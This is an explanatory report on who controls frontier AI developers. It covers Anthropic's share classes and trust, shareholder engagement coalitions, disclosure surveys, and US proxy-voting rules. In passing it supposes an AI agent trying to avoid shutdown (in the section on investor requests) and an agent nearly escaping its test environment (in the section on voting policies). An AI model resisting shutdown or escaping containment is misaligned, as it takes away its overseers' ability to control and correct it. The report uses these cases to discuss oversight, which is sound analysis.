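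The listing ended the private investors' right to their own board seat. The company also created a new share for its seven founders. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked existing shareholders to approve the new share. Those investors may have thought these changes were worth accepting in return for a listing that would let them sell their shares.

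Anthropic now has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but at most 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
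| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic's seven founders have far more votes than their financial stake would normally give them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. This implies that the company has about 16.9 billion shares and that the founders together own about 10% of them. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they all did, they would together own about 2% of the company and could still cast 50.1% of the general votes.

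### Electing the other three directors

The holders of Class F and Class A shares vote together on the three seats that the trust doesn't fill. If the founders voted their share for Dario Amodei and every Class A holder voted against him, he would win by 50.1% to 49.9%, even if the company issued more Class A shares. A majority of the founders decides how to vote their share, so any four of the seven can decide the election, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

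Outside shareholders could decide an election only if the founders failed to reach a majority. The founders' share of the vote would then be split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Seven founders could fail to reach a majority only if someone abstained or they disagreed three ways, but if one left, the other six could tie three to three.

The founders' share disappears once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect the three directors, but not all at once. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, an arrangement companies have traditionally used to resist takeovers. The trust's share does not expire, so even then Class A holders could not elect a majority.

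The trust's board majority is not fully secure, because the trust has less control over one of its four seats. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, explains that if the trust picks a new director for this seat, or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts controlled companies, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over its board.

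If the employees kept a director whom the trust wanted to remove, that director and the three whom the founders elect could outvote the trust's remaining directors by four votes to three. This may be part of what Mowshowitz (2026) means in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by saying that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The trust has appointed several directors, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and, in April 2026, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It does not appear to have removed anyone. It has also been slow to fill a vacancy. One of its appointees resigned in May 2026, and the board still had an empty seat in late October. In those months the trust had chosen only three of the six directors, and under the charter described by loops, the chief executive could normally break a tie.

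### Changing the trust's powers

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" to protect stockholders' interests, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article. The required supermajority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, suggested that stockholders might therefore be able to override the trust. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, changing some articles of an earlier charter required a special level of stockholder approval and the support of at least 75% of the board, or six of the seven directors on a full board.

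According to loops, Anthropic's charter in force in October 2026 had no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. If stockholders could still bypass the trustees, the provision allowing it had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by then.

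If the failsafe still exists and requires 75% of general votes (an invented figure), the founders would have 50.1% and need another 24.9%, or about half of the Class A votes. Outside shareholders could not weaken the trust on their own, but they might be able to stop the founders from doing so. They might not have this power if the threshold counts votes differently. An asset owner that cares about the trust should therefore find out exactly what the threshold is, because whether to weaken the trust may be the only important governance question on which its vote could matter.

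Trustees can also lose their independence without any change to the rules. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, and the founders helped choose the first trustees. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the move affected his decisions as a trustee, but trustees who know they might one day work for the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its executives.

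### Releasing a risky model

If Anthropic's executives wanted to release a model that outside testers considered dangerous, the trust couldn't directly forbid it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the registration document, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article published a few days before that document, says the trust can block important decisions, on terms that were not public. The two accounts are compatible if the trust acts through the directors it appoints. Before the listing, the company also had to notify the trust before taking some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trust time to speak to those directors.

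The board supervises the executives and could stop the release, but the decision might never reach it. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to refer such decisions to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If all seven board seats were filled, these two would have to persuade two more directors in order to stop the release.

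If the board refused to act, the trust could replace some of its directors. This would take time, and the fight could become public while the company was losing sales to competitors. No such dispute appears to have become public, so outsiders don't know whether the trustees would replace directors over one. At OpenAI, by contrast, the safety committee can halt a release directly, so it is clearer how a release could be stopped. However, the committee's members belong to a foundation with a large financial stake.

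### What outside shareholders can block

According to the registration document, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any ..." put to stockholders. The founders' voting majority also applies to shareholder proposals, so if the founders opposed a proposal asking Anthropic for outside safety tests, it would fail even if every other shareholder supported it.

Delaware law leaves investors some protection. Holders of a class of shares get a separate vote on any charter amendment that would worsen that class's rights. Stockholders can also sue directors for failing to balance the interests that public benefit corporation law requires them to consider. An investor could argue that the company was too reckless or too cautious, though the directors would probably win if they had considered the matter properly.

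Investors knew these terms and bought the shares anyway. Anthropic sold most of the 1.127 billion Class A shares in the offering, and existing holders sold the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Investors paid $83 a share, or about $93.5 billion in total, for between 6% and 7% of the company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for a PBC. Some may have, since nobody knows what the shares would have sold for with ordinary voting rights, but the terms clearly did not cause the listing to fail.

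### Large investors without votes

Amazon and Google hold non-voting Class N shares in Anthropic. If they sell them to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A shares with one vote each. This would reduce the influence of other Class A holders but not the founders' influence. At its listing, Anthropic privately sold another $26.0 billion of Class N shares, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026).

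These investors may still have influence because Anthropic needs further funding and computing equipment from them. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the listing and had agreed to provide up to $10 billion more, subject to conditions. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of shares, and it also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it.

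A supplier that can delay equipment or hold back a loan may well matter more to Anthropic's executives than a pension fund with 1% of the Class A votes. Such a relationship can quickly become important in a crisis, as Microsoft's did at OpenAI in 2023. There is no public evidence that Google, Amazon or Broadcom has used its position to make Anthropic more or less careful about AI risk.

### SpaceX and control by one person

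SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, has a much simpler arrangement. Its listing in June 2026 concentrated power with its chief executive, Elon Musk, whereas Anthropic's divided power among seven founders and a trust, as The Jerusalem Post observes. xAI started in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation but dropped that status the following year, so the people who control a company can evidently abandon the form after adopting it.

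Because Musk has sole control, outside shareholders who thought a model was too dangerous would need to persuade only him, but they would have no co-founders or trustees to appeal to if he disagreed. At Anthropic, three founders who shared the concern would need only one more to control the general vote, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

### Protection or a missing check

Supporters of these structures can point out that they let a company make an expensive safety decision without fear that investors will replace its board. At an ordinary listed company, a hedge fund with a few percent of the shares could campaign to replace directors who had delayed a profitable model. At Anthropic, such a campaign would be pointless unless the founders supported it. The founders' pledges also give them less financial reason to hurry, since they will keep only a fifth of any gain in the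 value of their shares.

Giving up votes has not generally cost investors money either. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control improves returns, because founders of the most promising companies are best able to demand it.

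Critics can answer that outside investors are sometimes more cautious than founders. Meta, whose founder also controls most of the votes, spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Anthropic's founders could ignore a similar warning just as easily. The trustees might not, but neither the public nor the outside shareholders choose them. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four members in October were a global health leader, a national security expert, a former central banker and a physicist.

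Which side is right depends partly on whether a company's outside shareholders would be more careful than the people who control it. The answer could differ between OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, and it may change over time. Founders who are cautious today could become less cautious if a competitor overtakes them, and shareholders would then have no vote to stop them.

Pressure to take risks also comes from sources that no share structure can block. In Mowshowitz's reading of the registration document, Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier AI unless the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. Anthropic also had roughly $800 billion of computing commitments in late October. It has to pay for these no matter who elects its directors, so even the most independent board has a strong reason to keep releasing models that sell.

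## Shareholders' private dialogue with listed companies

A large shareholder worried about AI risk can usually get a meeting with a listed company. These discussions are private and often continue over several years. Outsiders learn about them mostly from what the investors choose to publish.

### How an engagement works

An investor first has to choose which companies to talk to. Norway's sovereign wealth fund had stakes in close to 9,000 companies in 2024, according to Reuters' *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024). If 20 of its staff each handled ten companies a year, the fund would reach about 2% of them. Investors tend to pick companies in which they have large stakes, where the possible harm is serious, and which they think they can persuade. Picking persuadable companies is sensible, but it means an investor's success rate overstates its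 influence over a typical company.

The investor then needs a specific request. Suppose an asset manager owns 1% of a listed AI developer and worries that criminals could use the developer's models for cyberattacks. The manager could ask that, by next June, an outside body test every new model's ability to aid cyberattacks before release and the company publish a summary of the results. The company would find this harder to evade than a request to "manage AI responsibly", which it could agree to without changing anything.

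Investors already make precise requests on subjects other than AI. LGIM, the asset management arm of the British insurer Legal & General, announced extra voting sanctions from 2024 for S&P 500 companies that lagged their peers while paying the chief executive more than 300 times as much as a typical employee. On AI, LGIM mentioned only the need for "baseline expectations" in the same announcement.

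The manager's first letter normally goes to the company's investor relations staff. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social impact, says in its 2025 progress report, *Plugging the AI transparency gap*, that these staff may know the company's policies well and introduce investors to its experts, or may keep investors away from those experts. Microsoft let one group of investors speak to its Chief Responsible AI Officer. A manager that gets no further than investor relations can ask to speak to the director who chairs the relevant board committee.

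US securities law generally stops a company from telling one shareholder important facts that it hasn't told the rest. The manager in the example therefore has good reason to ask the company to publish its test results instead of showing them in a meeting.

The stewardship firm EOS, part of the asset manager Federated Hermes, judges progress by four milestones. EOS raises the concern at the right level of the company, the company accepts that the concern is serious, it produces a credible plan, and it carries out the plan. In the example, a friendly meeting with a director might reach the second milestone, and a promise to hire an outside tester might reach the third. Only the fourth changes how the company handles its models. Even then the risk may not fall, because the company could read a worrying test result and release the model anyway.

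If the company stalls, the manager can escalate by writing a joint letter with other shareholders, criticising the company in public, voting against the director responsible or proposing a resolution. San Francisco's and Vermont's public pension funds have policies that allow votes against directors when poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders, according to *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026). Each step uses up some of the company's goodwill, and in the United States a shareholder with more than 5% of the company may face heavier disclosure duties if it presses management too hard.

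One engagement with Microsoft got further than most. Shareholders were concerned that government agencies were using its products to abuse human rights, particularly those of Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. Microsoft agreed to an independent assessment, hired the law firm Foley Hoag to carry it out, and published the method, findings and recommendations. The engagement clearly succeeded in securing disclosure. The World Benchmarking Alliance cites it as good practice but does not report that Microsoft changed its contracts with the agencies as a result.

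### What investors ask for on AI

In August 2023 Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which manages Norway's fund, published its expectations of companies in *Responsible artificial intelligence* (Tangen and Smith Ihenacho). The paper holds boards accountable for how their companies develop and use AI. It asks companies to be able to explain how their systems were designed, trained and tested, and how they "align with human values and intent". It also asks them to give auditors or regulators enough information to verify an AI system, and to have their systems and risk management independently audited over time. It places particular responsibility on companies that develop or own AI systems. A year later Carine Smith Ihenacho, the fund's governance chief, told Reuters that companies still had a lot of competence to build.

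Legal & General also published its first expectations in 2023. According to its *Governance*, they cover board accountability, assessing and reducing risk, and openness about how the company uses AI. In 2024 the firm continued to engage with Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

EOS at Federated Hermes concentrates on the people algorithms affect. Its *EOS Digital Governance Principles* (2025) asks companies to disclose what they use algorithms for, explain how the algorithms work, give users choices and eliminate unintended bias. Royal London Asset Management's *Sustainable and ethical AI investor expectations* covers ethics and environmental harm, including energy use, and sets different expectations for companies at different points in the AI supply chain.

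| Investor | Main requests | Risks the requests mostly address | Bearing on catastrophe or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund (Tangen and Smith Ihenacho) | Accountable board, explainable systems, human oversight, independent audits | Privacy, security, discrimination, misinformation | Some: "additional controls" on systems that pose particularly severe risks |
| Legal & General | Accountable board, risk assessments, transparency | Any, depending on what the company assesses | Indirect |
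| EOS at Federated Hermes | Disclosure and explanation of algorithms, user choice, removal of bias | Bias, users' rights | None direct |
| Royal London Asset Management | Governance of environmental and ethical impacts | Energy use, bias, privacy | None direct |

NBIM's expectations come closest to addressing catastrophic risk, but they let each company decide which systems are dangerous enough to need extra controls and what those controls should be. They call for "effective human oversight and control" alongside privacy and non-discrimination, and a bank could meet that expectation by having an employee check its automated loan decisions. An investor worried about loss of control would need to ask a developer, for example, whether its staff could stop an AI agent that was trying to avoid being shut down.

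Broad requests may still help. An independent audit can test for racial bias or for the ability to design a weapon, depending on the auditor's instructions, and a board with no knowledge of AI is unlikely to oversee either risk well. An investor that has secured a general commitment to audits can ask at the next meeting what the auditors test for.

Investors treat job loss mostly as a business question. SHARE's *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a Canadian group that engages with companies on investors' behalf, cites a United Nations estimate that AI will affect 40% of jobs worldwide. *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI*, by the accounting firm EY, draws on conversations in late 2025 with stewardship leaders at institutions representing $55 trillion. It concludes that companies should say more about their workforce strategy,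 their spending on AI and their directors' technical skills, though such disclosure would not commit them to keeping or retraining anyone.

Sodali & Co's *Investor expectations and company disclosures on governance of AI*, a 2026 review of 65 investment managers, finds that most are converging on similar expectations of companies: skilled boards, a formal AI policy, risk management that covers AI risks well beyond cybersecurity, and disclosure that connects these. At least 15 of the managers described engaging with companies on AI in their stewardship reports.

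They differ more over why it matters. The San Francisco and Vermont funds treat AI as a risk to the individual company, whereas Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers, treats it as a risk to the whole economy. *Achieving effective AI governance*, published by Railpen, bases this view on Railpen's position as a universal owner. Railpen might therefore ask for safety measures that cost a company more than they save it, which the two American funds have no reason to do.

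Investors are still working out their aims. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) examines which real-world goals they could pursue and what help they would need. It draws on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries, and on 60 interviews.

### The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI

The largest joint engagement on AI with published results is the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, which the World Benchmarking Alliance convened in 2022. That September, 32 investors with combined assets of $6.9 trillion began asking 44 technology companies in the United States, Europe and Asia to publish ethical principles for AI. The request was narrow and easy to meet and check. Within about a year and a half, 19 of the 44 had published principles for the first time.

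Some of them would have done so anyway. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the coalition started, and governments were drafting AI laws, so every large technology company had new reasons to publish a policy. Part of the increase probably also came before the investors' letters. Among 100 companies that the World Benchmarking Alliance had followed since 2020, the number with AI principles rose from 14 to 15 by 2021 and then to 30 by early 2023, when the investors had been contacting companies for only a few months.

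A rough comparison with other companies is more favourable to the coalition. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which tracks 200 companies, counted 33 with AI principles in 2021 and 71 in September 2024, an increase of 38. This comparison assumes that the 33 come from the same 200 companies and that none of the 44 targets had principles at the start, which leaves 123 other companies without principles (200 − 33 − 44). If 19 of the 38 newcomers were targets, then 43% of the targets (19 of 44) published principles, compared with about 15% of the other companies (19 of 123).

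This comparison can't settle the matter because the investors chose their targets, and may have chosen prominent companies that were already under pressure or close to publishing. The starting figure is also uncertain, since the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Investor Statement on Ethical AI* gave it as 20 out of 150 companies. Better evidence is that some companies privately told the coalition that investors' interest had prompted or sped up their decision. The coalition therefore probably deserves credit for some of the 19, though where investors only sped up a decision, they gained a policy some months earlier.

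In the second phase, which began in February 2024, the investors made harder requests. They want companies to show who oversees AI, how they apply their principles to particular products, and how they assess AI's impact on human rights, especially in high-risk uses. By November 2025 the coalition had grown to 64 investors with $11.3 trillion in assets, along with 14 civil society groups, and had expanded its target list to about 80 companies.

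Since 2022, 52 of 76 companies (68%) have replied in some way and 31 (41%) have met investors. The first figure includes replies from the first phase. For the second phase alone, PRI (2025) reported 37 replies and 26 active dialogues from a list of 80 companies, although the work was still under way. No figure comparable to the 19 out of 44 appears to be public for the second phase, so we don't know how many companies have changed their practices because of it.

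Data on the wider industry don't fill the gap. The number of companies with a formal AI governance body, such as an ethics committee, rose from 19 in 2023 to 41 in 2024, but the second phase had barely started by then. The number of companies whose published AI principles explicitly cover human rights also rose, from about 31 to about 38, although their share fell from 60% to 53% because the total number of companies with principles grew faster.

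The coalition has had the least success with the companies that matter most for frontier AI. Of the world's five largest technology companies, only Microsoft engaged actively. Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta gave investors no more than a cursory acknowledgement in the second phase. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, stopped responding after a productive first conversation in 2024. Telecoms companies were much more willing, and 15 of the 20 on the list agreed to talk.

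Size probably explains some of this. Companies that dealt only with the World Benchmarking Alliance's researchers had on average twice the revenue of those that dealt only with the investors. A giant company can ignore a coalition letter with little consequence while still meeting its biggest shareholders one at a time, which may be how Legal & General came to engage with three of the companies that avoided the coalition. Companies that refuse to talk may also still act on ethical AI, as Nvidia has by publishing a detailed policy.

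Companies that responded often argued that the requests didn't apply to them. One chipmaker told investors that its job was to make chips fast, reliable and energy-efficient for the companies that develop the algorithms. Others said they used AI too little to need a commitment. The coalition set up separate working groups for chipmakers, telecoms companies and online platforms, partly to prepare investors for such answers.

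The coalition's organisers now want it to escalate. They suggest formal talks with boards, shareholder resolutions, and publishing the names of companies that don't reply. The progress report already names these companies.

### The October 2026 statement

Caldecott reports that a coalition with more than $11 trillion in assets issued a joint statement on AI governance in October 2026, covering published principles and policies, board oversight, evidence of implementation, and assessments of impact. Caldecott doesn't name the coalition or the signatories, but the description closely fits the Collective Impact Coalition. The assets are about the same, and the four topics match the requests in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Investor Statement on Ethical AI* (2024), which opened the second phase. If it is the same group, the investors have mostly repeated their requests from two and a half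 years earlier.

The $11 trillion probably overstates the signatories' influence over AI companies, because figures like this normally include everything they manage, such as bonds and property, and not just their shares in those companies. Signing also doesn't oblige an investor to vote against a company that ignores the statement.

None of the four topics is specific to catastrophic risk or loss of control. A developer could publish principles, give a board committee responsibility for AI, describe its procedures and assess its effect on privacy without testing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. At a large conference of responsible investors that month, Caldecott heard many calls for AI policies but very little about what the policies should contain. However, investors who disagree about AI can more easily sign a vague statement.

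### What companies disclose

Many large companies still don't meet even these general requests. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, found that 28% of S&P 100 companies disclosed both board oversight of AI and an AI policy for 2025. In the AI Company Data Initiative's survey of how almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors use and govern AI, about 40% reported oversight by the board or one of its committees, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it*. The two results are compatible, since Glass Lewis required a policy as well as oversight.

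The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) concludes that many companies are experimenting with AI faster than they are formalising accountability for it. Among major technology companies, 38% publish ethical AI principles but none discloses the results of human rights impact assessments, according to Sustainable Investor's *Global Benchmark Highlights AI's Human Rights Blind Spot*. The Microsoft assessment seems to contradict the finding on disclosure, but it covered the company's products for government agencies in general and may not have counted as an assessment of AI.

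Disclosure can be a poor guide to risk. Nintendo has no separate AI policy, so it would do badly in most of these surveys, yet it publicly avoids using new generative AI tools to design its games. SAP, the German software company, discloses details that are much more useful than a set of principles. It puts every AI project through an ethics assessment, has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years, and turns down projects that fail. An investor could ask SAP each year how many it turned down and why, and compare the answers.

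Comparing SAP with another company would be harder, because few companies report the same things. *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, by experts from a group that advises on trustworthy AI investment, says investors often discuss trustworthiness in principle but rarely assess it in practice. It would help if developers all reported a few of the same figures, such as how many of their models an outside body tested before release, or how many serious incidents they recorded. These figures would still need careful interpretation, because a company that looks hard for incidents will report more of them than a company that doesn't.

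### Evidence on whether engagement works

*Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015), the best-known study of engagement, predates the AI boom. It examined 2,152 engagements on environmental, social and governance subjects that one large asset manager conducted with 613 US companies between 1999 and 2009. The manager achieved its aim in 18% of them, typically after more than a year and several contacts. Shares in the companies that agreed then did better than expected, while shares in those that refused performed as expected. Success was more likely at companies that cared about their reputation and had the capacity to change. Cooperation between investors also helped on environmental and social subjects.

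The 18% is not directly comparable with the coalition's 43%, because the asset manager made many kinds of requests, some of them expensive, while the coalition, in its first phase, asked companies only to publish a set of principles. An investor that counted every reply as a success could report a 68% success rate.

The 18% figure doesn't measure the manager's influence either. If 10% of the companies would have made the same change without any engagement, the manager caused a change at only 8% of them. Researchers can't observe what the companies would have done otherwise, and they can't assign engagements at random, because investors decide whom to approach. The manager also recorded its own successes. Share prices may have risen because the changes made the companies more valuable, or because well-run companies with good prospects were more willing to agree to the changes.

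Results from corporate governance probably apply best to requests for AI policies and board oversight. These requests, like a request to let shareholders elect every director each year, cost a company little, and anyone can check whether it has complied. The coalition's first phase fits this pattern. Asking a developer to delay a profitable model is more like asking an oil company to pump less oil, and a high success rate for low-cost requests is very weak evidence of how often companies would agree to such costly ones.

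Results are also easier to measure in climate engagement than in AI engagement. Companies report their greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes under widely used standards, so investors can ask for a 30% cut and check whether it happened. Researchers still struggle to separate the effect of engagement from changes in regulation, technology and energy prices. AI has no comparable unit for the chance that a model helps an attacker or escapes human control. Investors have to settle for evidence about precautions, such as outside tests and limits on what an AI agent can do, and hope they work.

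Ownership may matter even more than measurement, because investors have little power to escalate at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic, where founders or executives can outvote outside shareholders. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have no controlling shareholder, so investors who agreed could put real pressure on those companies' directors.

Private dialogue can also be too slow. An engagement that takes eighteen months can still be useful for a factory that will run for thirty years, but an AI developer may release several models in those eighteen months. Asking a company to change one model is therefore likely to fail even if the company is sympathetic. Investors would do better to ask for a rule that applies to every future release, such as outside testing before launch, and check at each launch whether the company followed it.

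## Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders who fail to persuade a company in private can vote against its directors or put a proposal about AI to its annual meeting. When shares are bought with a pension fund's money, another firm often decides how to vote them.

### Who casts the vote

A pension fund with a separate account can vote its shares itself, have the asset manager follow the pension fund's policy, or let the manager decide. In a pooled fund, the pension fund owns units in the pool rather than shares in the companies, so the manager normally votes.

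When a manager lets clients in a pooled fund choose a voting policy, it divides the fund's votes in proportion to each client's money. If a pension fund supplied 2% of the money in a pooled fund that owns 10 million Microsoft shares, the manager votes 200,000 of those shares under the policy the pension fund picks. A client usually picks one policy from the manager's list for every company and can't give instructions on a single proposal, so the choice helps the client influence votes on AI only if a policy on the list covers AI.

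Most investors vote before the meeting by giving a *proxy*, which authorises someone else to cast their votes as they instruct. The company sends them a proxy card to fill in and a proxy statement that describes each item to be voted on. A pension fund that has lent its shares to another investor can't vote them unless it gets them back in time.

### Proxy advisers and AI systems

An asset manager with shares in thousands of companies has far more votes to cast than its staff can study. Many managers therefore buy voting recommendations from a *proxy adviser*. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis have about 90% of this market.

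Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that shareholder proposals on social matters averaged 34% support when ISS backed them and 10% when it opposed them. ISS may have changed investors' votes, or it may have judged the proposals the way investors would have anyway.

Both advisers are under political attack in the United States. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the rules for proxy advisers, accusing them in the order of promoting "radical politically-motivated agendas" (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026, *The 2026 Proxy Season*). Several states have passed laws that make it harder to advise a vote against management, though courts have blocked some of them. In response to the Texas law, a smaller adviser, As You Sow, temporarily changed its guidelines to side with management on every vote at companies headquartered or legally registered in Texas (Westcott,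 2026, *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*).

Some managers, including JP Morgan and Wells Fargo, have replaced the advisers with internal AI systems, according to *AI Stewardship in Motion*, by the shareholder campaign group Majority Action. Glass Lewis said it would stop offering its standard voting guidelines after the 2026 season and use AI to help clients apply their own policies. In January 2026 Brian Daly, an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, suggested that managers could use AI agents to cast the votes as well.

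Using AI to decide votes could let a small pension fund afford its own voting policy instead of relying on a standard one. But an AI system may misread a proposal, and the manager may be unable to explain the vote. A system that has learned from past votes may also keep rejecting proposals on AI risk because investors rejected most of the earlier ones. A pension fund could check for this by asking the manager to run the system on last year's ballots and explain the results.

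### Three voting policies

Majority Action reported in February 2026 that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds mentioned AI in their voting policies. Large investors usually revise these policies every year, so the finding may not hold for the 2027 voting season. San Francisco's and Vermont's pension funds, which are smaller than those 25, were the first US public pension funds to hold boards accountable for AI in their voting policies. Railpen also has such a policy.

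| Investor | When it may vote against a director | What it says about shareholder proposals on AI |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders, and the board's oversight, response or disclosure is insufficient | Nothing specific in its AI wording |
| Vermont | Poor oversight of AI has materially affected shareholders; it decides case by case | Nothing specific in its AI wording |
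| Railpen | Egregious social impact together with inadequate governance of AI | Will consider supporting them, including on human rights, misinformation and jobs |

Suppose criminals use a developer's model to do $1 billion of damage to hospitals, and the developer's share price doesn't move. Railpen could vote against the responsible director if it also found the company's governance inadequate. Under its policy, San Francisco generally won't base votes on a company's AI oversight unless there has been a material incident, and its test for acting after one is whether shareholders were harmed. Vermont's test is similar, so neither fund would have clear grounds to act.

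All three policies respond to harm that has already happened. If a developer's staff barely stopped an AI agent from escaping its test environment, none of the policies would clearly call for a vote against anyone. An investor worried about catastrophe would need a different trigger for votes against, such as a developer releasing a frontier model without outside testing.

### How a proposal reaches the ballot

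In the United States, SEC Rule 14a-8 lets shareholders put a proposal in the company's proxy statement, so they don't have to pay to contact every shareholder themselves. To qualify, a shareholder must have owned $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The proposal can't exceed 500 words, and each shareholder can submit only one per meeting.

If a company plans to publish its proxy statement on 10 April, as it did the year before, shareholders' proposals must reach it by about 11 December. If it plans to leave a proposal out, it then has until about 20 January to tell the SEC and the proposal's sponsor.

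The rule lists the reasons a company may exclude a proposal. Companies often argue that a proposal concerns ordinary business, which the law leaves to managers, or that they have already done what was proposed. They can also exclude a proposal if it repeats one that won too little support in the past three years. The minimum is generally 5% of the vote the first time, 15% the second and 25% the third.

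The SEC's staff used to judge whether a company could exclude a shareholder proposal. The company would ask for a *no-action letter*, in which the staff agreed not to recommend action against it for leaving the proposal out. In November 2025 the staff stopped giving their views on nearly all such requests. To get a letter saying the staff had no objection, a company then only had to state that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion. Zepralka and colleagues counted about 191 exclusion notices in the 2026 season, of which 158 received such a letter.

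Westcott estimates that companies left out 22% of shareholder proposals in the first half of 2026, compared with 24% in 2025, although investors had feared many more exclusions. Shareholders also filed fewer proposals. Some companies may have held back from excluding them because a sponsor could now sue without having to argue against an SEC letter in the company's favour.

In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals. The SEC's staff agreed with it on five, sponsors withdrew three and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, including one on responsible AI, and none went to a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). At the 2025 rate, two or three of the seven would have gone to a vote.

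Sponsors of excluded proposals can go to court, and six did so in the 2026 season. *SEC Hangs Up Its Whistle on Shareholder Proposals* (Hunter, 2026) cites a consultant who says five of the lawsuits ended well for the sponsors. Westcott's account suggests four, since three companies settled and one lost in court, while the other two companies won. None of the six cases was about AI. A lawsuit costs far more than writing a proposal, so suing suits a large pension fund much better than a small investor.

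### The rules for 2027

Rule 14a-8 was still in force in early December 2026, but in August the SEC's staff had stopped responding to all company requests to exclude shareholder proposals and had also stopped issuing "no objection" letters (Grannis, Mainoo and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Further Modifies Its Rule 14a-8 Response Process*). Companies that plan to exclude a proposal must still give notice at least 80 days before they file the proxy statement and explain their reasons.

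On 16 September the SEC (2026) proposed abolishing the rule itself, arguing that it exceeds the agency's legal powers and intrudes on state law. The public had until 20 November to comment, and a final decision could come before the 2027 season, according to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026). McRitchie, who files many proposals and opposes the change, is asking Congress to ensure that the current rule still applies to proposals already submitted. Experts cited in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) say lawsuits could delay abolition.

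If the federal rule were removed, state law and each company's governing documents would determine which proposals go on the ballot. Texas already lets companies require a sponsor to own $1 million or 3% of the shares for at least six months and to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the shares. A large pension fund could easily meet the $1 million test, but contacting so many shareholders could be expensive. Dell adopted these terms after its shareholders approved a move to Texas in June 2026. Webb and Gambetta report fears of a "race to bottom" in which states compete to attract companies by weakening shareholders' rights.

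The SEC also wants to change what happens when a shareholder uses the meeting to raise a proposal that the company left off the proxy card. Under the plan, the company could vote its shareholders' proxies on that proposal if it briefly described it, said how it would vote and gave shareholders a box to tick if they objected (WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026)). If the box were left blank for 90% of the shares voted by proxy, the company could vote all of those shares against a proposal on AI safety.

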